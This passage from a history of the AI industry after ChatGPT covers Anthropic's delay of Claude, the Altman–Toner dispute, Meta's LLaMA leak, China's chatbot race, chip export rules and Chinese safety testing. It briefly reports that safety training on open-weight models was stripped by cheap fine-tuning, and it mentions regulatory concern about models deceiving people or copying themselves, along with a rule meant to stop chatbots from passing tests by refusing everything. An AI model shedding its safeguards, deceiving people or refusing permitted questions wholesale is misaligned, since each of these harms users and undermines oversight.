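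Imbrie and colleagues counted Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, because the company was giving up future revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their conclusion that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. They thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was a less effective signal, partly because ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it.

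Suppose, as a made-up example, that delaying a launch costs a company 50 in lost revenue but earns it a reputation for being careful worth 35. A careless company would lose 15 by waiting, so it launches. A careful company also places a value of 30 on not starting a race, so it comes out 15 ahead by waiting. An observer who sees a company wait can then conclude that it is careful.

If the product is not ready and would have earned only 10, the careless company also waits, because it gains 25 by doing so. The delay then no longer distinguishes it from a careful company. Outsiders therefore need to know roughly how much a company gave up by waiting, and they don't know this about Anthropic.

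Anthropic may well not have been ready to launch in the summer of 2022. It was a small company, and months later it was still building the systems to serve customers. But OpenAI wasn't ready for ChatGPT's users either, and it launched anyway. If Anthropic was unprepared, it could still have launched, but less profitably.

Anthropic's sacrifice is also easy to overestimate in hindsight. Perrigo thinks holding Claude back probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei has called the decision very expensive. But the decision is a signal of how much Anthropic was willing to give up, which depends on what it expected to lose at the time. Most OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to attract tens of thousands of users. If Anthropic had similar expectations for Claude, holding it back would have seemed a fairly small loss. Perrigo's account suggests that Amodei expected more than that, but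 there is no public forecast from 2022 to check it against.

A signal also has to reach its audience, and Anthropic publicly explained the delay only in March 2023, when it was ending. The explanation could help customers and governments judge the company from then on, but it came too late to reassure OpenAI. The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders cared about in 2022 than of successful signalling. CSET acknowledges that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

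The delay also did not commit the company to anything afterwards. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, some people in the AI safety community complained that it had led them to believe it would not push the frontier forward. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said Amodei had made such a commitment to him, and others had got the same impression from senior staff, but nobody had quotes. The participant did not think Anthropic had broken its formal commitments on releasing models. Anthropic did later withhold a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in April 2026, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, but one delay of a few months in 2022 would not have been enough to predict that.

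### Altman's reaction to the paper

Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over the CSET paper and that it was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data behind its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The New York Times obtained the email, and the blog post *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* reproduces parts of its report. In the published passages, Altman did not dispute the paper's account of either launch. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of AI developers.

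Altman also tried to have Toner removed from the board. Toner said in May 2024 that he had lied to other directors to do this (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). A source also told The New Yorker that directors compared notes and found Altman had wrongly described some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

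Ilya Sutskever, who later voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, had also disliked the paper. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had supported removing Toner at least at one point. He objected to a director praising a competitor, and no longer remembered the paper's criticism of OpenAI.

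The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, within weeks of the paper's publication, but the paper was not the main cause. Toner said on the TED AI Show that directors were already seriously discussing firing him, and Sutskever testified that he had considered it for at least a year.

### Meta releases LLaMA

Meta had less reason than Anthropic to be confident about chatbots, because BlenderBot had flopped and Galactica had lasted three days. On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, or weights. It offered no public web page for trying the models, but researchers at universities, companies, governments and non-profit organisations could apply for the weights and run the models on their own computers. The licence did not allow commercial use. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who could not afford to train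 such models themselves.

Meta designed LLaMA mainly to be cheap to use. A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. A small model may need extra training to perform as well, but it then costs less each time it answers a question. Meta trained its larger LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it was less than a tenth of the size.

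ChatGPT probably did not prompt Meta to build LLaMA. According to Meta's documentation, training ran from December 2022 to February 2023, so it began around the time ChatGPT came out, and Meta must have spent some time before that collecting and filtering the text. Meta had also released a model on similar terms in May 2022, when it let researchers apply for OPT-175B, which was about the size of GPT-3. LLaMA's release very soon after training is weak evidence of a rush. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months, but a base model for researchers needs less preparation than a public chatbot.

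### The leak

On 3 March, a week after the release, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the message board 4chan. People shared the files through BitTorrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of it to others. Meta tried to get copies taken down but continued to give researchers access, saying its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

Meta's application form could keep out people with no research background, but it was unlikely to keep a popular model secret for long. If a company gives a file to 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

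Hobbyists and researchers quickly made LLaMA easier to use. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that could run it on a laptop. The software stored each parameter less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the memory needed for the smallest model's weights from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the same small model. They had fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in total. Developers could now build a basic imitation of ChatGPT without a large company's budget, though Alpaca was much less reliable and often produced false information.

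### Why Meta could not take it back

OpenAI could retrain ChatGPT when users found a jailbreak, and Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations overnight, because both companies ran their chatbots on computers they controlled. But someone who downloads a model's weights has a complete working copy, so the developer cannot read the user's messages, close an account, add a filter or replace a faulty version. Getting a website to remove the files doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

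Built-in refusals do not solve this, because a user can remove them with further training. In October 2023, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that it had undone the safety training of one of Meta's later chat models for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities.

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the wider disagreement over models with public weights. Critics fear that people will modify these models to find security holes in software or to get instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and that the models will help hostile countries catch up. These critics have proposed export controls, licences and legal liability. Supporters reply that open distribution speeds up innovation, and that the transformer and much of the software behind language models spread this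 way.

The supporters had the better case on LLaMA. The model was weaker than GPT-4, which millions of people could soon use, so it gave most criminals little they could not get elsewhere. But a developer must judge the risk before release and cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Meta's early experience with LLaMA is therefore weak evidence of whether releasing the weights of a much more capable model would be safe.

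### Why a company that is behind gives its models away

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Unlike LLaMA, it could be used commercially, and the new licence gave far more people access. It was not open-source in the strict sense, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence and nobody could use its output to improve other large language models. Meta also did more safety work than it had for LLaMA. It released versions trained for chat with RLHF and said more than 350 people had taken part in red-teaming.

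The leak cannot have prompted Meta to build Llama 2, since the company says training had already begun in January. It may have made the open licence easier to choose, because restricting access had just failed. But Meta also faced political pressure to be more restrictive. In June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the company for releasing LLaMA with so few protections.

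Whether it makes commercial sense to give a model away depends on how much a company could earn by selling access to it. Suppose the market leader can earn 100 from selling access and a trailing company can earn only 10. Giving a model away might be worth 15 to either of them, because outside developers improve it and build tools for it. The leader would lose 85 by doing so, but the trailing company would gain 5. The trailing company's free model would also make it harder for the leader to charge high prices, since some of the leader's customers could get something nearly as good for free.

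Zuckerberg made part of this argument to investors in April 2023. He said that Meta did not sell cloud computing, so it had less reason to keep its software to itself, and that it would benefit if the rest of the industry adopted and improved its tools. Meta makes its money from advertising and could use better models in its own apps even if other companies had them too. A Google researcher similarly argued in an internal memo, which became public in May, that Meta was the clear winner from LLaMA's leak because so many outsiders were now improving its model for free.

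A leading AI company may still give away a smaller model to discourage competitors, as Altman proposed in his October 2022 email, if that model doesn't bring in most of its revenue. Anthropic had no advertising business, so giving Claude away would have cost it its main source of income, whatever it thought of the safety risks.

Releasing weights also suited Meta after its recent embarrassment over Galactica, because whoever builds a chatbot on an open model gets much of the blame when it produces nonsense. Meta did not announce its own general assistant, Meta AI, until September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT launched. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all released assistants sooner, although Meta had already distributed a capable model widely, beyond any company's control.

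| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT's launch | A working chatbot, Claude, which it had not released | BlenderBot 3, OPT-175B and Galactica, whose demonstration it had withdrawn |
| Main releases | Claude, 14 March 2023 | LLaMA, 24 February 2023; Llama 2, 18 July 2023 |
| Who could use them | Organisations that requested access, and users of partners' products | Approved researchers, then anyone who found the leaked files; with Llama 2, most businesses and individuals |
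| Stated reasons | It waited in order to do safety research and avoid starting a race, and released Claude once the public had similar systems | It wanted to widen access to research and benefit from outside improvements, which explains the openness better than the dates |

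## Chinese firms' scramble to match ChatGPT in 2023

Google and Microsoft were competing with a product their users could already try, but the Chinese market was still open because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. Some people got around the block, and those who couldn't had still heard of ChatGPT. In January 2023, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* (Gordon, 2023) reported from Hong Kong that speakers and conference audiences there were wondering how ChatGPT would affect China's technology industry.

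China's government had already set a goal, in a 2017 national plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. In December 2022, the annual meeting that sets the country's economic policy made AI a priority for the coming year. The meeting came only about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the decision probably reflected older plans more than alarm about OpenAI.

### The first attempts

On 3 February, a company in Hangzhou launched ChatYuan. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) calls it the country's first ChatGPT-style chatbot. Six days later the company suspended the service, saying that the chatbot had broken existing regulations. A later notice attributed the suspension to maintenance. Many users blamed an answer that had spread online, in which ChatYuan described weak growth, a property bubble and a pessimistic outlook for China's economy,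 but nobody outside the company confirmed this. ChatYuan did have a political filter and refused to comment on Xi Jinping, China's leader, but a list of forbidden words does little to block a pessimistic answer about a topic such as exports.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai followed on 20 February with MOSS, named after a computer in a Chinese science-fiction film. The announcement drew tens of millions of hits on the social network Weibo, and MOSS crashed within hours. The next day the team closed it to the public and apologised, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT-Like Platform In China Crashes Just After Launch, Team Apologises* (2023). The team said it lacked the computers and engineering experience to serve so many people, and that an academic laboratory could not build a model close to ChatGPT's ability. MOSS had about a tenth as many parameters as ChatGPT, which had 175 billion according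 to SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023).

Investors expected more from Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine. Its Hong Kong shares had jumped 13% on reports that it would launch a chatbot in March. On 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot in Beijing. Semafor reported that he talked over a recorded video of the chatbot answering questions about the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, solving a logic puzzle and producing a marketing image. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% during the event, then partly recovered. The Edge Singapore put the remaining drop at 6.4%, or about $3 billion of the company's value.

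Li admitted that Ernie Bot was "not perfect yet". He said Baidu had to launch it that day because of "huge demand in the market", and that users' feedback would quickly improve it, according to Dao Insights' *Baidu stock shares drop following ERNIE chatbot release*. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT to learn from users' feedback, but nobody had been waiting for it. Baidu had announced Ernie Bot weeks in advance, so people were comparing it with ChatGPT, which they had heard about for months.

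Only people with an invitation code could try Ernie Bot. Later in March, Baidu held a closed meeting with business customers instead of a public event, and its shares fell by up to 4.5% that morning, Reuters reported in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*.

Other large companies followed. The e-commerce group Alibaba opened its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, to businesses and to users it had invited on 7 April, according to EqualOcean's *12 Leading Chinese Companies in the AI Large Model Sector*. SenseTime, best known for image recognition, presented its SenseNova models the same month, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, launched its Spark model in May. ByteDance and Tencent, which owned the most popular apps, were among the last to launch, although both had plenty of money and engineers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began testing its chatbot with outside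 users on 17 August, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, presented its Hunyuan model in September.

### New companies

Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in February 2023 that he would put $50 million of his own money into building a Chinese OpenAI. He stepped back in June because of ill health, and Meituan bought his start-up, Light Years Beyond, after only about four months of independence. It is therefore hard to tell whether the plan would have worked.

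Wang Xiaochuan, a co-founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in April with about $50 million. By October he had raised another $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Yang Zhilin, a language-model researcher who had studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in the spring and released its chatbot, Kimi, in October. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion the following February, with Alibaba as the main investor. DeepSeek was also founded in 2023.

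Two of the best-known start-ups, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, were older than ChatGPT. Researchers from Tsinghua founded Zhipu in 2019, and former SenseTime employees founded MiniMax in 2021. Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* describes Zhipu as state-backed, and the company raised about 2.5 billion yuan (some $340 million) in 2023. ChatGPT's success mainly made it easier for the two companies to raise money for work they were already doing.

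Alibaba invested billions of dollars in at least five of the leading start-ups while also developing its own models, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. The start-ups competed with Alibaba's chatbot, but they all needed large amounts of computing power, which Alibaba rents out. Owning stakes in several rivals also protected Alibaba if its own model fell behind.

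### The "war of a hundred models"

By September, companies were announcing new models almost daily. A senior Tencent executive called it a "war of a hundred models" (The Japan Times, 2023). State media soon adopted the phrase, which in Chinese plays on the name of the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a 1940 Communist campaign against the Japanese army.

Chinese organizations had launched more than a hundred models by July 2023, but the total depends on what one counts. In late May, a research institute under China's science ministry counted 79 models with at least 1 billion parameters, including 38 from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong province, according to China Daily. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reported that the consulting firm CCID counted about 130 models that companies, universities and research institutes had launched between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them since January 2023. In September,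 the brokerage CLSA also gave a figure of at least 130, which it said was 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for the United States. CLSA's figure may not be a separate count, since it matches CCID's.

These totals overstate the number of rivals to ChatGPT. A model with 1 billion parameters is less than 1% the size of GPT-3. Some of the models processed images or did one narrow job, others were research projects that never became products, and a developer could make a new one fairly cheaply by fine-tuning Meta's Llama or another open model. The number of chatbots that the general public in China could legally use is a better measure of the competition, and it was close to zero until the end of August.

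### Chips

In October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the US government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but slower connections to other chips.

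Connection speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers split the work between hundreds or thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step of training, and slow connections leave them waiting longer. The A800's slower connections were therefore a nuisance for companies training large models, but the chip was still very powerful.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to a summary in Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, roughly $10,000 each, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies were stockpiling because they feared the US government would ban the A800 as well.

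In October 2023, the US government announced export rules under which slow connections to other chips no longer exempted a chip from restrictions. The rules were due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia said in a filing on 24 October that the government had told it they applied immediately to the A800 and the similar H800, as well as to the original chips they were based on. By then, Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023. More than $5 billion of orders for 2024 were at risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023).

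A rough calculation shows how much the chips limited Chinese developers in 2023. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An A800 can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, and in practice a developer might get 40% of that. A thousand of them would then need

3 × 10²³ / (1,000 × 0.4 × 3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A thousand A800s cost around $10 million, so any of the large companies and several start-ups could afford to train a model the size of GPT-3.

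GPT-4 was much harder to match. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training it took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 65 times as many, which would keep the same thousand chips busy for more than five years. A company that received a quarter of the 100,000 A800s and used them all for one training run could still do it in less than three months. But the chips arrived gradually, the slower links would leave them idle some of the time, and a company also needs chips for experiments and for answering its users. The export rules therefore did little to stop Chinese firms from matching the ChatGPT of November 2022, but they were a bigger obstacle to catching up with GPT-4, and the gap could widen once the stockpile was out of date.

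### Data and experience

Chinese developers also had less text to work with. The internet contains much less Chinese than English, as The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* notes. Even MOSS, built by a Shanghai university, was better at English than Chinese, according to a local journalist who tried it before the crash.

Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023) reported that companies also kept their data to themselves, so each had to do much of the same basic work. Qiu Xipeng, who led the MOSS team, thought the solution was to share a general model that companies could adapt to shopping, education or medicine. Instead, companies largely built their own models that year. Li, of Baidu, later complained that the "war of a hundred models" had wasted enormous resources, especially computing power,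 according to China Media Project. He had a point, although a company with a leading model would naturally prefer fewer competitors.

China had plenty of AI researchers. In 2021 it produced twice as many AI papers as the United States, and 70% more of the papers in the most-cited tenth, according to a Nikkei Asia study that Gordon cites. But it was short of people who had trained a very large language model, tuned it on human feedback and kept it running for millions of users. Few people anywhere had done this before 2023, and many of them worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The MOSS team described this shortage in its apology. Its members knew how to build a language model but had never run a popular service.

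### From the draft rules to the final ones

China finalised its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images, sound and video, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT launched. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that regulators started again almost at once because they had written the rules with deepfakes in mind, meaning fake images or recordings of real people. The rules required labels, which make sense on a fake video but do much less about a chatbot's answers. The rules also covered only services provided over the internet.

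The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, published a draft regulation on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than four weeks after Baidu presented Ernie Bot. *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (Ye, 2023) reported that companies would have to submit a security assessment before offering such a service to the public. DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), lists Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, as one of its translators.

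No chatbot could have complied with the draft, which required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate". OpenAI had said in its ChatGPT launch post that it did not know how to achieve this. After Chinese academics and companies objected, the central government issued a milder version in July, only three months after the draft. This version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August.

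| | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, in force from August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
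| After a forbidden answer | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of their own; penalties under existing laws, warnings and suspension |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Must uphold "Core Socialist Values" |

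The government gave way on almost everything except politics. Removing the fines made little difference, since they were only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and the real threat to a company like Baidu was suspension. The exemption for research was much more important, because it let a company train any model and use it internally, and required permission only for opening the model to the public.

The CAC had written the draft alone, but six other government bodies, including the ministry of science and the commission that plans the economy, signed the final version. The China Project took this as a sign that officials who wanted a strong AI industry had gained influence over the rules. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) adds that the economy was weak after a two-year crackdown on technology companies and the government wanted the private sector's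 help. ChatGPT therefore influenced the rules by alarming the officials responsible for censorship and giving other officials a reason to stop them from going too far.

### Getting permission

The final measures require an assessment of any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but in practice it covered chatbots for the general public. Official documents and later reporting suggest that a company had to go through four steps:

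1. It files its algorithm with the CAC's registry, explaining how it trained the model and which datasets it used. The registry publishes a shortened version.
2. It assesses the model's safety, or pays another organisation to do so, and submits a report.
3. CAC officials put their own questions to the model.
4. Once it has approval, it can open the service, but it must handle complaints, stop illegal output and report it.

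The best description of the third step comes from a July 2024 Financial Times report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team came to the company's office and tested its model in a conference room. The company failed the first time and was not clearly told why. It asked other firms how they had passed, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. This is one anonymous person's experience, from a year after the first approvals, but several people involved in the reviews told the newspaper that officials tested models with long lists of questions, many about politics and Xi.

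The Cyberspace Administration of China approved the first eight services at the end of August 2023. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu, Baichuan, SenseTime, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, and its shares rose by as much as 4.8%. The government had approved more than 40 models within about six months, according to OODA Loop, and MERICS later counted 117.

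### How much the rules slowed the launches

Heavy regulation, which MERICS blames for China's late start, only partly explains the first few months. There were no draft rules until April, and by then MOSS had crashed for lack of computers and Baidu had chosen to show a recording. But the suspension of ChatYuan probably made other companies more careful, since it showed that existing rules could end a launch.

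Regulation mattered more from the spring onwards. Baidu's Ernie Bot was open only to invited users for five and a half months, from 16 March to 31 August, while Google kept Bard behind a waiting list for about seven weeks. If Baidu would otherwise have moved as fast as Google, the rules delayed it by nearly four months. That estimate is probably too high, because Baidu was also short of chips and still improving the model, and it released a better version in June.

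The delay gave Baidu something close to the staged release that OpenAI had skipped. The rules slowed public launches more than the development of new models, because research was exempt. Services for businesses also faced less scrutiny, so companies could earn money from their models while they waited for approval to launch publicly.

### What the models had to pass

The CAC did not publish the test it used for the first eight services. TC260, a national standards committee, released detailed draft requirements in October 2023, after those services had opened, and a final version in February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is still the clearest evidence of what the government wanted companies to check. Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime, iFlytek and Zhipu were among the organisations that helped write it.

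The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the state's image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business offences such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and health. The last two are serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses such as medicine.

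A company should write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.

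Without the limit on refusals, the easiest way for a chatbot to pass a political test would be to refuse to answer. The limit apparently did not change how chatbots treated the most sensitive subjects. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots still rejected questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and Baidu's told users to try a different question.

The 90% pass mark is also less strict than it sounds. If a company writes 2,000 questions, 50 of them about one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those 50. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5% if it answered everything else correctly. CAC officials could still notice such a failure in their own tests.

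Much of this, apart from the political requirements, resembles what OpenAI was trying to do with its moderation filter and refusals. However, the tests deal almost entirely with what a chatbot writes, rather than what a more capable model might enable someone to do. The document tells providers in one sentence to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test questions or pass mark for any of these. OpenAI had paid experts to look for several of them in GPT-4, though no law required it to.

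So in 2023 China had a public authority that could stop a chatbot before its release, which the United States lacked. The authority focused mostly on censorship, but a government that can make companies submit 2,000 questions about politics and discrimination could also make them submit questions about weapons. China has kept the system, and a national standard based on TC260's document took effect in November 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*.

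### Claims to have caught up

In May 2023, iFlytek promised that its model would overtake ChatGPT in Chinese by October. In June, Baidu said Ernie had outperformed ChatGPT on several measures. In August, Tencent said the model it was still developing was already one of the best in China.

Independent evidence from the time is thinner and less flattering. Reuters tried Ernie Bot in March and found that it had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors and avoided political questions. In May, the C-Eval paper reported that only GPT-4 averaged more than 60% on a large set of Chinese-language exam questions, and that all the Chinese models tested, including MOSS, scored lower. In June, Lin (2023) wrote in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* that Chinese models had not got beyond launch events and were not yet good enough to sell.

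Baidu may still have been right about its June model, which was newer than the one Reuters had tried. But Baidu chose the measures, and good scores on published exam questions do not guarantee good conversation. The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT had already shown that people could prefer a model's answers without it scoring better on standard tests. Matching ChatGPT also meant less by June, because OpenAI's best model was now GPT-4. A company that had just caught up with the original ChatGPT had done so about seven months after its release and still trailed GPT-4.

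When the first Chinese chatbots opened in August, some users told Jiang that they were content to keep using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. People who could already use ChatGPT were not typical of China's internet users, though, and for most of the others, a slightly weaker chatbot in good Chinese was much better than none. By the end of the year, Baidu said Ernie Bot had more than 100 million users.

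### Who was left by 2026

Baidu's early lead did not last. By February 2025 it faced fierce competition and had announced that it would make Ernie Bot free (Fortune, 2025). GeekPark's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, names four product families that had spread generative AI around the world alongside ChatGPT. The two Chinese ones are DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, and Ernie Bot is not on the list. This is one article's selection rather than a market survey, but it is consistent with Baidu losing its lead. ByteDance had started testing its chatbot five months after Baidu presented Ernie Bot, and it could promote the chatbot through its popular apps.

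Most of the better-funded start-ups also survived. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was still releasing major models that year. Baichuan had narrowed its business to medicine. Many of the hundred or so other models of 2023 had no obvious way to earn money, and that September investors were already predicting a shakeout.

### Work that began before ChatGPT

Chinese laboratories had been building large language models for years before the rush. The government-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brought together more than 100 scientists from universities and companies to build a family of four models called Wu Dao. According to *Large Language Models for Chinese*, one of them, with 2.6 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on tasks in Chinese and English. *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, April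 2023) examined 26 large Chinese models, many of which came from collaborations between government, companies and universities.

The science ministry's institute counted new models by year in the report that ThePrint covered:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 |
| 2023, to late May | 19 | 18 |

Sixty of the 79 Chinese models came out before 2023. Releases rose sharply in 2021, after GPT-3, and fell slightly in 2022. CCID's count suggests a second increase in 2023, with 64 models in seven months compared with about 66 in the previous four years. The two organisations used different definitions, but both found that China had dozens of large models before it had an equivalent of ChatGPT.

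Baidu's history shows how the earlier work helped and where it fell short. The company introduced its first Ernie model in 2019, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. But that model was for interpreting text, like the BERT model that Google used in search, and could not hold a conversation. Baidu kept the name as the technology changed. By late 2022 it had researchers, computers and several generations of models, but it still took until March 2023 to produce a chatbot, and even then it was not ready to show it live.

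ChatGPT's launch therefore redirected an existing effort more than it started one. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu would have kept training large models without it, with continued government support, but the launch led them to turn those models into public chatbots within months. It had a larger effect on the start-ups founded in 2023, because Wang Huiwen and Wang Xiaochuan came from delivery and search and entered the field only after ChatGPT had shown how popular such a product could be. The launch's clearest direct effect was on the generative AI rules. The CAC had finished regulating this technology five days before the launch, and it would have had little reason to start again so soon without ChatGPT.

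## What became normal for release speed and review

Before ChatGPT, leading laboratories often announced a model months before most people could use it. Within a couple of years of the launch, companies usually released new models to customers the day they announced them and replaced them a few months later. The change had begun before ChatGPT, though, and in the second half of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed work on their strongest models.

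### Waiting lists before ChatGPT

OpenAI was at its most cautious with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

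Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay did not keep it out of circulation. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, and it lost little by waiting because it was not selling GPT-2.

The image generator DALL-E 2 was different because people wanted to use it and rivals were close behind. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and set up a waiting list. In May the company was admitting up to 1,000 people a week. In July it said it would invite a million people over the following weeks, and on 28 September it dropped the waiting list.

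Competition probably explains a good part of this. Midjourney, another image generator, opened to the public in July, and in August Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion. From then on, OpenAI's waiting list mostly sent people to competitors. OpenAI said it could admit everyone because it had improved its filters with what it had learned from early users. That may well be true, but better filters don't easily explain why the pace jumped in the same month that Midjourney opened. Three days after OpenAI dropped the list, Altman wrote his email to the board about releasing a language model before Stability did.

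| OpenAI model | Announced | Open without a waiting list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-3 | June 2020, to selected developers | November 2021 | 17 months |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Just under 6 months |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The same day | None |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | The same day, for paying ChatGPT subscribers | None for subscribers |

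These dates show how long people waited for a model after it was announced, not how long the company had it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before announcing it. The wait therefore shrank partly because companies began announcing models later, when they were ready to sell them.

### Models as software

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025 that the company had at first shipped models rather like hardware. It made one expensive launch after a long wait, the model had to be right, and nobody expected to update it. He called ChatGPT "kind of the beginning" of a shift towards working more like a software company. OpenAI made frequent updates and withdrew those that did not work, which he said lowered the stakes of each one.

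The lack of a waiting list was one of the "accidental decisions" that shaped ChatGPT, according to the notes to an August 2025 interview with Turley in Lenny's Newsletter. By then, OpenAI had made speed a deliberate policy, and the same notes describe a habit at the company of asking whether work was "maximally accelerated". Gergely, in *Inside OpenAI*, had already called the product's pace "breakneck" after its first year.

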